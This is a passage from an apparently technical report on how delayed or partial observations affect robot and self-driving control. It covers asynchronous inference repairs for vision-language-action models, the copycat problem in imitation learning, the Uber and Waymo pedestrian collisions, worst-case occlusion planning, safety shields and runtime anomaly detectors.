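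In the lane-keeping example from the previous section, this removes the weaving. A policy that has a record of steering 0.8 metres left can subtract that from the old one-metre reading to get the remaining 0.2 metres. From then on, its path matches the one in the column for fresh readings.

That car followed an exact equation, but when chance plays a part, the agent can recover only the best possible estimate of the present, which gets worse with delay. If random disturbances push an object about one centimetre in either direction at every step, the typical error after nine steps is three centimetres. The agent can use its remembered actions to work out what it has changed itself, but they help little in detecting a child who has since stepped onto the road. The number of augmented states also grows quickly with delay when actions are discrete. With ten possible actions and a delay of three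 steps, each old observation splits into a thousand augmented states.

*JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to make this kind of forward prediction for vision-language-action models. The network takes the model's encoding of the old observation, the robot's position and the next *d* actions, and predicts the encoding *d* steps later. In training, recorded demonstrations supply both the actions and the later observation. In operation, the network uses the actions the robot is already committed to, and the model plans from the predicted encoding instead of the old one. The paper reports better task success and smoother motion in simulation and on two kinds of real robot.

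### Robots that compute while they move

A robot loses time if it stands still while its model computes. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of the model π0.5, which needs about 150 milliseconds per computation. A robot that acts 20 times a second then waits for three steps after every eight it carries out. Asynchronous inference removes these pauses by letting the robot continue its current action chunk while the model computes, as in the delay tests described earlier, but the observations are just as old.

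The inference delay is the number of control steps that pass while the model computes. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, defines it as

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor$$

where *δ* is the computing time, Δ*t* is the length of a control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 150 milliseconds of computing and 50-millisecond steps, *d* is 3. An object on a conveyor belt moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 3 centimetres in that time.

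The new chunk starts at the moment the camera took the image, so its first three actions are already out of date when it arrives. The robot should start at the fourth action because, as Chen points out, starting at the first would repeat movement it has already made. The image also keeps ageing as the robot works through the chunk. If the robot carries out eight actions before switching again, the last one starts ten steps after the image was taken, when the object has moved 10 centimetres.

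The size of *d* depends heavily on the hardware. For the model π0 at 50 steps per second, Agouzoul lists estimates of one step on a good consumer graphics card, two on a computer small enough to fit on the robot, and 13 on a remote server reached over 4G and a slow cloud connection. Published values are not always comparable, because researchers round differently. In *DEFLECT*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 57, 79 and 152 milliseconds for π0.5 on three graphics cards. At 30 steps per second, they round these up to two, three and five steps, while Agouzoul's definition would round them down to one, two and four.

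### What the repairs do as the delay grows

Agouzoul tested four repairs on the same small model, SmolVLA, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The table gives approximate success rates. Ranges cover versions trained for different maximum delays.

| Method | What it changes | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | Fits the new chunk to the actions under way | 75% | 20% |
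| Real-time chunking in training | Teaches the model to continue those actions | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| Shifted time offsets (VLASH) | Supplies the robot's future position | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| Correction head (A2C2) | Adjusts each action to the newest observation | 70% | 58% |

A 20-step delay is long but realistic for this model. On an older consumer graphics card, SmolVLA took 405 milliseconds per chunk, which is about 20 steps at 50 steps per second. Each figure comes from 400 trials, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

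Real-time chunking addresses the jerk when the robot switches from one chunk to the next. It fixes the actions the robot will carry out during the computation and generates the rest of the new chunk to follow on from them, as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. The rest of the chunk is still based on the old image, which probably explains why the method performed best of the five without delay but about the same as no repair beyond eight steps of delay. It also adds about 65 milliseconds of computation, which lengthens the delay it is meant to repair by three steps at this control rate. The version that moves the work into training adds no computing time. It held up well in Kinetix, a set of fast two-dimensional physics tasks such as catching and balancing, but its success fell by about half in LIBERO. Agouzoul suggests that LIBERO's longer chunks, of 50 actions, may be the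 cause.

*Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the compute-heavy part of real-time chunking with a direct calculation. The method compares the new actions with the old ones and pulls the earliest new actions closest to the old plan. In the paper's Kinetix tests, success without any repair dropped from 91.5% with no delay to 49.0% with a delay of four steps. At that delay, real-time chunking reached 61.4% and the new method 68.3%. But in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, the model GR00T without any repair did no worse at three steps of delay (68.6%) than at one (68.0%), though a smoother switch between old and new actions still helped a little.

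VLASH comes closer to the delay-augmented state. It calculates where the robot will be when the new chunk starts by adding the actions already under way to the robot's last measured position. The model receives this future position with the old image. Training pairs the same image with robot positions from different moments, each with the correct actions from that moment on, so the model learns to rely on the position for timing.

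VLASH's success rate hardly fell with delay in LIBERO when training covered delays of eight or 16 steps. In that test, however, the model received the robot's true future position from recorded demonstrations, which no working robot has, so Agouzoul treats the scores as an upper limit. Most objects in LIBERO also stay put until the robot touches them, so the model mostly needs to know where the arm will be. In Kinetix, where VLASH had to predict the future position, training for delays of up to 15 steps instead of up to four improved results at delays of six steps or more but lowered them by nearly ten percentage points at low delays.

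*RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on shifted offsets, but gives the model the age of its image as an extra input. The system keeps a queue of half-finished actions and completes one at each step, which shortens the time from observation to first action for π0.5 from 273 to 93 milliseconds. It succeeded in 44.1% of 1,800 trials on tasks with moving objects, in a simulator that keeps running during computation, compared with 35.5% for the benchmark creators' own method. That gain combines faster output with offset training, so it is unclear how much the offsets contributed. Adding a small network that feeds the current image directly to the action generator raised success to 46.9%.

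A2C2 relies on new observations even more. Its correction head is a small network that runs at every step, in about 7 milliseconds, and uses the newest observation to adjust the action that the large model planned earlier. In LIBERO it led every other method from four steps of delay onward, by about ten points up to 15 steps. In Kinetix its success rate stayed above 90% at eight steps of delay, where success without repair was below 40%. This is only partly evidence for rebuilding, because the head succeeds by getting a new image rather than inferring what has changed since the old one.

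DEFLECT, the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains the model to anticipate instead. During training, a frozen copy of the model plans one chunk from an old observation in a recording and another from an observation a few steps later. The model being trained receives only its usual delayed input, and training pushes it towards the chunk from the later observation and away from the other, so it learns how similar scenes usually develop. DEFLECT treats the chunk from the later observation as the better one without checking which would have worked better.

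With GR00T N1.7 in LIBERO, the benefit grew with delay. Success rose from 92.3% to 93.6% at a delay of one step, and from 50.4% to 73.1% at four steps. However, about half of the gain at four steps came from extra training alone, since the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning without preferences reached 62.3%. For a π0.5 model that had already trained on shifted offsets, the preferences added only 1.4 points at four steps.

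Zhu and colleagues also tested real robots, with 30 trials per task. When a robot had to place a cube in a cup on a moving conveyor and then retrieve the cup, it succeeded in 47% of trials without repair, 83% with shifted offsets and 90% with preference training as well. Shifted offsets added 11 successes, and preference training added two more. The large gain from shifted offsets makes sense, because a model can predict the motion of a belt at constant speed from an old image.

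### When history teaches a policy to repeat itself

The main objection to memory comes from imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded expert behaviour. Extra history should help such a policy, but sometimes makes it worse. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, using the example of a car at a traffic light. The expert brakes while the light is red and accelerates once it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the one where the light changes. It would be 99.7% accurate over a recording of 300 steps, but on the road the car would never drive off, because the policy would keep repeating its own braking.

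This is the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which a policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the right action in the training data but does not cause it. Wen and colleagues propose two conditions for it: the expert's actions change little from step to step, and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. A single frame usually doesn't reveal the previous action, but two frames often do.

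They tested this on six simulated bodies, training each policy to imitate an expert using the last two observations. They then used a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its predictions were more accurate for the imitator than for the expert on all six bodies, and for the humanoid, the error was nearly 40 times smaller for the imitator. The more predictable a policy was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

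Ordinary validation does not reveal the fault. Wen and colleagues note that giving a policy more history improves its fit to unseen expert recordings while its performance in operation gets worse. An engineer has to let the policy act to detect the fault.

One remedy for a policy that copies its previous action uses a second network that tries to recover that action from the policy's internal encoding, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The next action is usually almost the same as the previous one, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the encoder is trained to remove only what the two actions do not share. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) instead trains a separate memory to predict how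 the action changes, which cannot be done by copying the previous action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a simpler method for driving, which hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

Defenders of memory can reply that the training objective is at fault here. A policy that learns from rewards gets nothing for waiting at a green light, and an explicit belief calculation contains no previous action to copy. In imitation learning, an expert can label the situations the policy gets into, including waiting at a green light. This works but takes a lot of the expert's time.

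The reply is sound but limited, and the problem remains. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or repeated questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Some researchers reject causal confusion as the diagnosis and instead blame covariate shift, in which a policy's own errors lead it into situations missing from its training data.

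The paper adds a new form of shortcut, which arises in correction networks. Such a network receives the base policy's planned action as an input and is trained to predict the operator's action minus that planned action. It can reproduce part of the target exactly by copying its input, and no amount of data removes this shortcut. The A2C2 head has a similar input and target. Its strong results suggest that the shortcut did little harm in those simulations, though Agouzoul's comparison did not test for it.

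The two main ideas in this section are also in tension, because the delay-augmented state gives a policy its own recent actions, which are the input a copycat policy relies on. Qu and colleagues report a related trade-off in methods that condition on the actions under way, where a strong tendency to continue the earlier movement makes the robot smoother but less responsive to change. VLASH reduces the risk somewhat by converting the actions into a position before the model receives them. A policy that receives the raw action list needs to be tested on cases where the right action suddenly changes.

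### The memory that Uber's car discarded

A system that has a memory can also lose what it stored, as Uber's test car did in Tempe each time it relabelled the pedestrian. According to the NTSB report, the software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. When the label changed, the software no longer used the object's earlier positions, so it had only the goal to predict from. An object newly labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary.

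Elaine Herzberg was walking across the road with a bicycle at her side. The car's records show how her label and predicted path changed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
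| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car had enough time to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 45 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that over 1.4 seconds, so the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop. Even if the software had predicted one second later that she was crossing, the car could still have stopped in time.

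By 1.2 seconds before impact, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision. The software then suppressed braking for one more second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The system relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking down, and according to her phone records she was streaming a television show. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The prediction had other faults besides the lost history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some past positions, but it still predicted that she would move along the lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles there. Even the correct label would have given her no explicit goal, since the software assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had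 labelled her a pedestrian continuously, and it never labelled her a pedestrian at all. This is close to the belief that starts at zero, because the design made the true explanation very hard to reach, whatever the sensors recorded.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's possible goal. The company then simulated the crash with a later version. According to the NTSB, that version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision.

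Uber ran this simulation itself, with several changes at once, so it cannot show how much the better memory contributed. It may have contributed very little, because the new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, and if that label did not change afterwards, even the old software would have kept her past positions.

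## The case for assuming the worst about what is hidden

A rebuilt state is still an estimate, and it fails when the designers did not allow for what is actually there, as happened when Uber's software encountered a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. On the second view, the system should take only actions that remain safe for everything the hidden space could contain, rather than bet on one possibility.

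Most planners for cars follow the intended route until they detect a risk. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) instead want the car to follow the route only as long as it can prove that doing so is safe. They accept that such cars will drive more conservatively at first.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users that the cars could not have seen earlier: a car behind a city bus in October 2023, a cyclist behind a delivery truck in February 2024, and a left-turning vehicle behind an SUV in April 2024. Only minor injuries were reported.

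### How view and delay limit speed

In the simplest case, a car drives towards the end of what it can see, and something stationary may be standing just beyond. The car is safe if it can stop within the visible gap *d*. It travels *vτ* before the brakes act, where *v* is its speed and *τ* its reaction time, and then *v*²/2*a* while braking at a rate *a*. Setting the total equal to *d* and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

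$$v = a\left(\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - \tau\right)$$

The table uses a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software could apply.

| Visible gap | Reaction time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 8.8 m/s (32 km/h) |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 10 m | 0.3 s | 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) |
| 10 m | 1.5 s | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) |

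The last two rows roughly match the production driving computer and the large driving model from the first section, if the brakes act as soon as the plan is ready. A car that uses the large model and can see ten metres ahead has to drive more slowly than a car that can see only five metres ahead but reacts in half a second.

A car with a longer reaction time therefore needs a longer view, and the extra distance is its speed multiplied by the added delay. At 8.8 m/s, each extra tenth of a second requires another 0.88 metres of visible road, so a car whose reaction time rises from half a second to a full second needs another 4.4 metres to keep the same speed. An engineer deciding whether to spend money on a faster computer or a higher sensor mount can use this formula to compare the two in the same units.

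### Planning around a vehicle that may not exist

The formula assumes that the hidden object is stationary, but a hidden vehicle may be driving towards the car at an unknown speed. Orzechowski et al. handle this with set-based prediction, which works in three steps.

The planner lays the sensors' field of view over a map and finds each place where the edge of the visible area cuts across a lane. It ignores lanes that cannot lead to the car's route and lanes whose traffic has to give way. It places one virtual vehicle at every remaining edge and assumes very little about it. In the published tests, the vehicle could travel at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and its heading could vary by up to 22.5 degrees to either side.

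Next, the planner calculates everywhere this vehicle could be at each later moment if it accelerates or brakes as hard as its tyres allow and follows the lanes on the map. This region may include places the vehicle couldn't reach, but it must include every place it could. The region grows quickly, since on a road with a 14 m/s limit, a vehicle at 110% of the limit covers about 35 metres in the 2.25 seconds the planner allows for a stop.

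Finally, the planner checks whether a tenth of a second of normal driving, followed by braking to a standstill, would keep the car clear of all these regions. If so, the car drives that tenth of a second and the planner starts again. Otherwise, the planner tries slower versions of the plan, and if they all fail, the car carries out the stop that passed the check one step earlier. A car that begins with a safe stop available therefore always has one.

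Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a T-junction where a container hid one arm of the main road until the car was about two metres from merging. A planner that considered only visible traffic did not slow down for the first 2.1 seconds, then braked as hard as it could, too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. With set-based prediction, the car slowed to about 2.4 m/s by the time it could see far enough, and stopped for the vehicle that appeared, though it could have continued if the road had been empty.

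Ending a plan with a full stop is not always safe. A car that is already merging or crossing has to clear the lane instead, and stopping can itself cause harm, which a later section covers.

The proof also rests on assumptions. The car must detect everything within its view and know its own position on the map, and other road users must stay within the assumed limits. The virtual vehicles in this method drive along lanes that have the right of way, so the method leaves out a child running out between parked cars unless the designers add one. Nyberg and co-authors likewise promise to avoid only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules. A worst case can therefore omit what is actually hidden, just as a belief can. Its advantage is that the designers have to write the limits down, so a regulator can read them and question omissions such as the child.

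Most of this work concerns hand-written planners, but the check does not depend on how the plan was produced. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) turns a worst-case prediction of hidden obstacles into a filter that can adjust any controller's commands, so it could also be used with a learned policy.

### The objection that such cars stop moving

Critics say that a car that assumes the worst about every hidden space will hardly move in a city. They have a point, because a child could step out from between parked cars at any moment, even when the approaching car is only a metre away.

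Suppose a child needs *t* seconds to get from the edge of a parked car into the path of the moving one. Whenever the child appears, the moving car must either stop short or get past first. Counting only collisions with the front of the car, both options fail for some positions unless

$$v \le 2a(t - \tau)$$

A child running at 3 m/s crosses a 1.5-metre gap in half a second. If the car's reaction time is also half a second, no speed is safe. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the highest safe speed is 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h. If the car keeps its half-second reaction time but widens the gap between itself and the parked cars to 2.4 metres, it can drive at 4.2 m/s, about 15 km/h, though city streets often don't have that much room.

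*OnCue* (2026), a study of driving scenarios with hidden hazards, gives a rough measure of how much this assumption slows a vehicle. One of its planners braked for hypothetical hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. When no one was there, it covered the same median distance over four seconds as an ordinary planner with its desired speed cut to 30%. The researchers matched the two planners on 93 scenes from a study of occlusion, so the slowdown is presumably smaller on a typical road.

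One answer to the objection is to have the car remember what it has seen. The plain set-based method treats each blocked view as if the car had never seen what lies behind it. In another of the 2018 simulations, the car slowed for a lane that it had partly seen moments before a passing vehicle hid it. Suppose a car sees 40 metres of empty side road, and then a truck blocks the view. One second later, a vehicle travelling at up to 15.4 m/s could have entered only the farthest 15 metres or so, so about 25 metres nearest the car must still be empty. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) extends this reasoning to all earlier frames, keeping a possible hidden vehicle only if it could have followed a path that stayed out of sight in every one. The method still assumes the worst, but about fewer possibilities, so the first two views work better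 together than their advocates' arguments might suggest.

Another answer is to plan for the caution in advance. Nyberg and co-authors simulated a car approaching a crest, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. Its target speed was 15 m/s, it could brake at 5 m/s², and it replanned every 0.2 seconds. With one planning cycle as the reaction time, the formula above gives a safe speed of about 11 m/s for 15 metres of view.

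The first of the three planners compared ignored hidden space and could not stop for a stationary vehicle behind the crest. The second added a safety filter to the same planner. For two seconds the filter changed nothing, and then it braked hard, whether or not anything was behind the crest. If the road was clear, the car accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again.

The third planner took the filter into account when choosing its speed. It looks for the policy *π* with the lowest cost *J* in the likely case, where nothing emerges, but accepts only policies that avoid a collision in every case:

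$$\min_{\pi}\ J(\pi, \mu^{\text{hope}}) \quad \text{subject to no collision under any } \mu$$

Here *μ* is a way the surroundings could develop, and *μ*<sup>hope</sup> is the likely one. The planner builds a tree of short manoeuvres and keeps a branch only if it avoids the predicted traffic and ends where the car could still stop for anything that might be hidden. The car slowed smoothly before the crest, and the filter never had to intervene.

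This removes the sudden braking without weakening the guarantee, though the car still has to slow down. The test had a single lane and a crest whose position the planner knew. Nyberg and colleagues did not test a street lined with parked cars, where the blind spots are continuous and slowing early for them means driving slowly the whole way.

### Shields

A shield applies the same principle to any policy. It begins with a table Ω that lists, for each state *s* of the world, the actions that are safe there. When the system cannot tell which state it is in, the shield lets through only the actions that are safe in every state consistent with the history *h* of its observations and actions:

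$$\text{allowed}(h) = \bigcap_{s\,\in\,C(h)} \Omega(s)$$

*C*(*h*) is the set of those states. If they have no safe action in common, the shield blocks everything and the system is stuck.

How often a system that assumes the worst gets stuck depends on how precisely it describes what it doesn't know. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a robot that has to pass through a wall with two doors, one between heights 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot measures its height once, with a sensor that reads exactly 1 too high or 1 too low, and never learns which. If it moves until its reading, adjusted for that movement, is 1.5, its true height is either 0.5 or 2.5. Both heights line up with a door, so the robot can assume the worst and still pass through. But if it remembers only that its height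 is somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5, that range includes the wall between the doors, and it can no longer prove that any move is safe.

Pan and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a suitable memory and a safe strategy together. For 29 of 30 test problems from robotics, aircraft control and network traffic, it either found a strategy or proved that none exists.

In these problems, exact rules determine which states each sensor reading excludes. A neural network that interprets camera images provides no such rules, because it could produce almost any output in almost any state. Taken strictly, "every state consistent with the observations" then means nearly every state.

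In the TaxiNet benchmark, an aircraft steers along a runway's centreline by camera. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line as one of five values and its heading as one of three. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tried an earlier shield on this benchmark that considers only whether a state is possible, not how likely it is. The shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

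Shields for learned perception therefore use a weaker requirement than safety in every possible state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which is related to the calibration method from the rice-pouring tests. The network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

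The guarantee applies only to the set, and only while the images in operation come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A shield disturbs that condition because it changes what the aircraft does and therefore where it goes. The initial calibration data come from an unshielded aircraft acting at random. Scarbro and colleagues do not prove that the shielded aircraft itself stays safe, either for a single action or a whole run, and leave this to future work.

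Scarbro and Mangal instead use labelled images to estimate how often the network gives each output in each state. Since the data are limited, they estimate each probability as a range. The shield then tracks every belief consistent with these ranges, and allows an action only if its probability of being safe reaches a threshold under all of those beliefs.

In their worked example, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and state 2 accounts for the rest. The network then gives an output that has a 70–90% chance of occurring in state 1 and a 20–40% chance in state 2. At worst, the probability of state 1 becomes

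$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and at best it becomes 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 passes if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.6.

This shield does have a proof for whole runs, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls with every step. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of completing TaxiNet's 20 steps safely is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, which the method ensures at a chosen confidence level.

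The table shows how often simulated runs failed or got stuck, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. Obstacle is a grid world in which 50 states produce only three different observations. The "envelope" shield tracks all permitted beliefs, and the "single belief" shield uses one best estimate of the network's error rates.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
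|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The envelope looks like the best choice on TaxiNet, where 53% of its runs finished safely, compared with 49% for the single belief and none for the shield without memory. In Obstacle, it cut failures from 16% to 6%, but only 14% of its runs finished, compared with 32% for the single belief. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. A failure rate of one in four over 20 steps is far too high for a real aircraft.

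In a separate TaxiNet test using the perception data from the 2025 paper, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield was safer mainly because it blocked nearly everything.

The critics are therefore right about these cases, but the problem does not arise in every task. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, each observation left little doubt about the state. Every shield that Scarbro and Mangal tested completed 97–99% of runs safely at its best setting, and none got stuck. This suggests that assuming the worst reduces performance little when observations reveal most of the state, which is a reason to spend money on better sensors before shields.

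Some designers give up the guarantee to avoid getting stuck. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate each action's risk from recent history. Their controller rejects actions above a risk limit. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the least risky one. The controller can always act, but its safety depends on a learned estimate, which can have blind spots too.

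In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a finished policy and calculate how far the sensors' true behaviour can depart from the designers' model before the policy's guaranteed performance falls below a required level. An engineer who does not know how large an error to assume in the worst case can use this method to find out how large an error the policy can tolerate.

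### The Santa Monica collision

Regulators have to decide how much of this caution to expect in the case of the Waymo car that struck a child in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account based partly on video from the car and a school camera. At about 8:30 in the morning, the empty car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo hit her near its front right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its path. She did not need an ambulance.

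NHTSA's notice describes the SUV as double-parked, while according to the NTSB it was waiting in the queue. The SUV blocked the sensors' view either way, but a driver might be more likely to expect children to get out of a double-parked car outside a school than out of one in moving traffic.

The car's speed of 17 mph was below the 25 mph limit at that spot, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo compares the impact speed of under 6 mph with the roughly 14 mph its peer-reviewed model predicts for a fully attentive human driver. Wessling (2026) noted in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that outsiders could hardly check this comparison because Waymo had released no video.

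If the car and the human both brake at 7 metres per second squared from 17 mph, the stopping formula gives an impact at 14 mph for the human, rather than 6 mph for the car, when the human brakes about 0.3 seconds later. That is a plausible difference in reaction time, and it would make the car's response a good one.

However, the comparison seems to take the speed of 17 mph as given, and the investigators are asking about that speed. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. In the distance this car took to slow from 17 to 6 mph, it could therefore have stopped from the square root of 17² − 6², or just under 16 mph. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, it would have stopped before reaching her if she had come into view at the same distance. This rough calculation uses Waymo's own figures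 and leaves out the time the brakes take to build up, but it suggests that a small difference in approach speed mattered as much as the fast reaction.

Assuming the worst would have required more caution. By the parked-car formula, 17 mph is safe only if a child needs at least 0.54 seconds longer to reach the car's path than the car needs to react. If the child runs at 3 m/s and the car takes half a second to react, that means about three metres of clearance from the queue. Few streets offer that, and drivers routinely pass queues at such speeds. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that critics called for Waymo to suspend its service after the collision, while some local advocates defended it.

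NHTSA's investigation into whether the car was cautious enough covers an estimated 3,067 cars with the same generation of software. According to the notice, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were in the area. The investigators plan to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause.

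Set-based prediction cannot answer the regulator's question by itself. A child could be standing behind an SUV outside a school at 8:30 a.m. or at midnight, so the set of possibilities and the safe speed are the same at both times, even though a child is more likely to be there in the morning. To slow down more in the morning, a car needs an estimate of how likely a hidden child is, and someone has to decide how small that likelihood must be before the car may drive at 17 mph.

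## The case for detecting unfamiliar conditions while the system runs

Belief updates and set-based prediction both require someone to think of a danger before the system meets it. On the third view, nobody can do this for every danger, so engineers should let the policy act and add a runtime monitor that checks whether conditions still resemble those in which the policy works.

Hodge and colleagues point out that traditional safety assurance needs most safety knowledge in advance, but the designers of an autonomous system may not fully know where it will operate. The changes they list include some that few people would think to put in a training set, such as a sensor mounting that wears and starts to vibrate, or a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that more training data will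 not remove the problem, because everyday surroundings vary so much and change so often that any policy will eventually meet a situation it handles badly.

Many monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions need only recordings of normal operation, which are much easier to collect than recordings of accidents. A car with a monitor can also drive at normal speed until the alarm sounds, instead of slowing down for every parked van. But the alarm has to come early enough to be useful, and it can't sound so often that people switch it off.

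### Scoring how unusual a moment is

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes eight basic detectors for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each uses recordings of normal operation to learn what to expect, then gives every new moment a score that should rise when something is wrong.

The simplest approach measures distance from the training data. If *x* is a list of measurements, *μ* their normal average and Σ their covariance, which records how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

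$$z = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the measurements are a car's steering angle and its rate of turning, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. When both equal 1.5, the car is taking an ordinary bend and the score is 2.4. If the steering is at 1.5 but the car isn't turning, the score is 11.8, although each value is normal on its own. This detector could therefore pick up the clear ice that was missing from the camera image, but only once the car had begun to slide.

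The formula assumes that normal data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, does not need this assumption. Its score is the reconstruction error. However, a powerful autoencoder can also reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well, which gives them a low score.

Detectors may not need to be this elaborate. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use two statistics: an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report that this matches or beats more elaborate detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computation.

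Another family of detectors uses disagreement. Engineers train several models on different random samples of the same recordings, and each model predicts the next state. With *M* models, predictions *ŝ*<sup>(m)</sup> and an average prediction *s̄*, the score is

$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}-\bar{s}\big\rVert^{2}$$

The models learn nearly the same thing where data are plentiful but make different predictions where data are scarce, which raises the disagreement score. Mittag and colleagues warn against reading this score as the probability that something is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that the models are right, since five models trained in a simulator without ambulances could all make the same mistake about an ambulance alongside.

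Both kinds of score can be computed before the outcome of an action is known. A third kind compares the outcome with a prediction. A learned model takes the current state and action and predicts the next state, and a large error suggests that the world no longer responds as it did in training. One version draws several guesses from each of several networks and scores only the closest:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^{2}$$

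The detector compares what happened with the closest of its predictions, which keeps ordinary randomness from raising the score. It suits faults where each state is plausible on its own but the change from one to the next is not. For example, 40 km/h and 39 km/h are both normal speeds for a car, but losing only 1 km/h after a second of full braking is abnormal.

Prediction error can mislead because it also changes during normal operation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the error typically rises later in an episode, particularly around contact with objects. A detector that compares the end of a run with its beginning may therefore raise a false alarm. Comparing each moment with the same moment in a fault-free run removes this shared trend.

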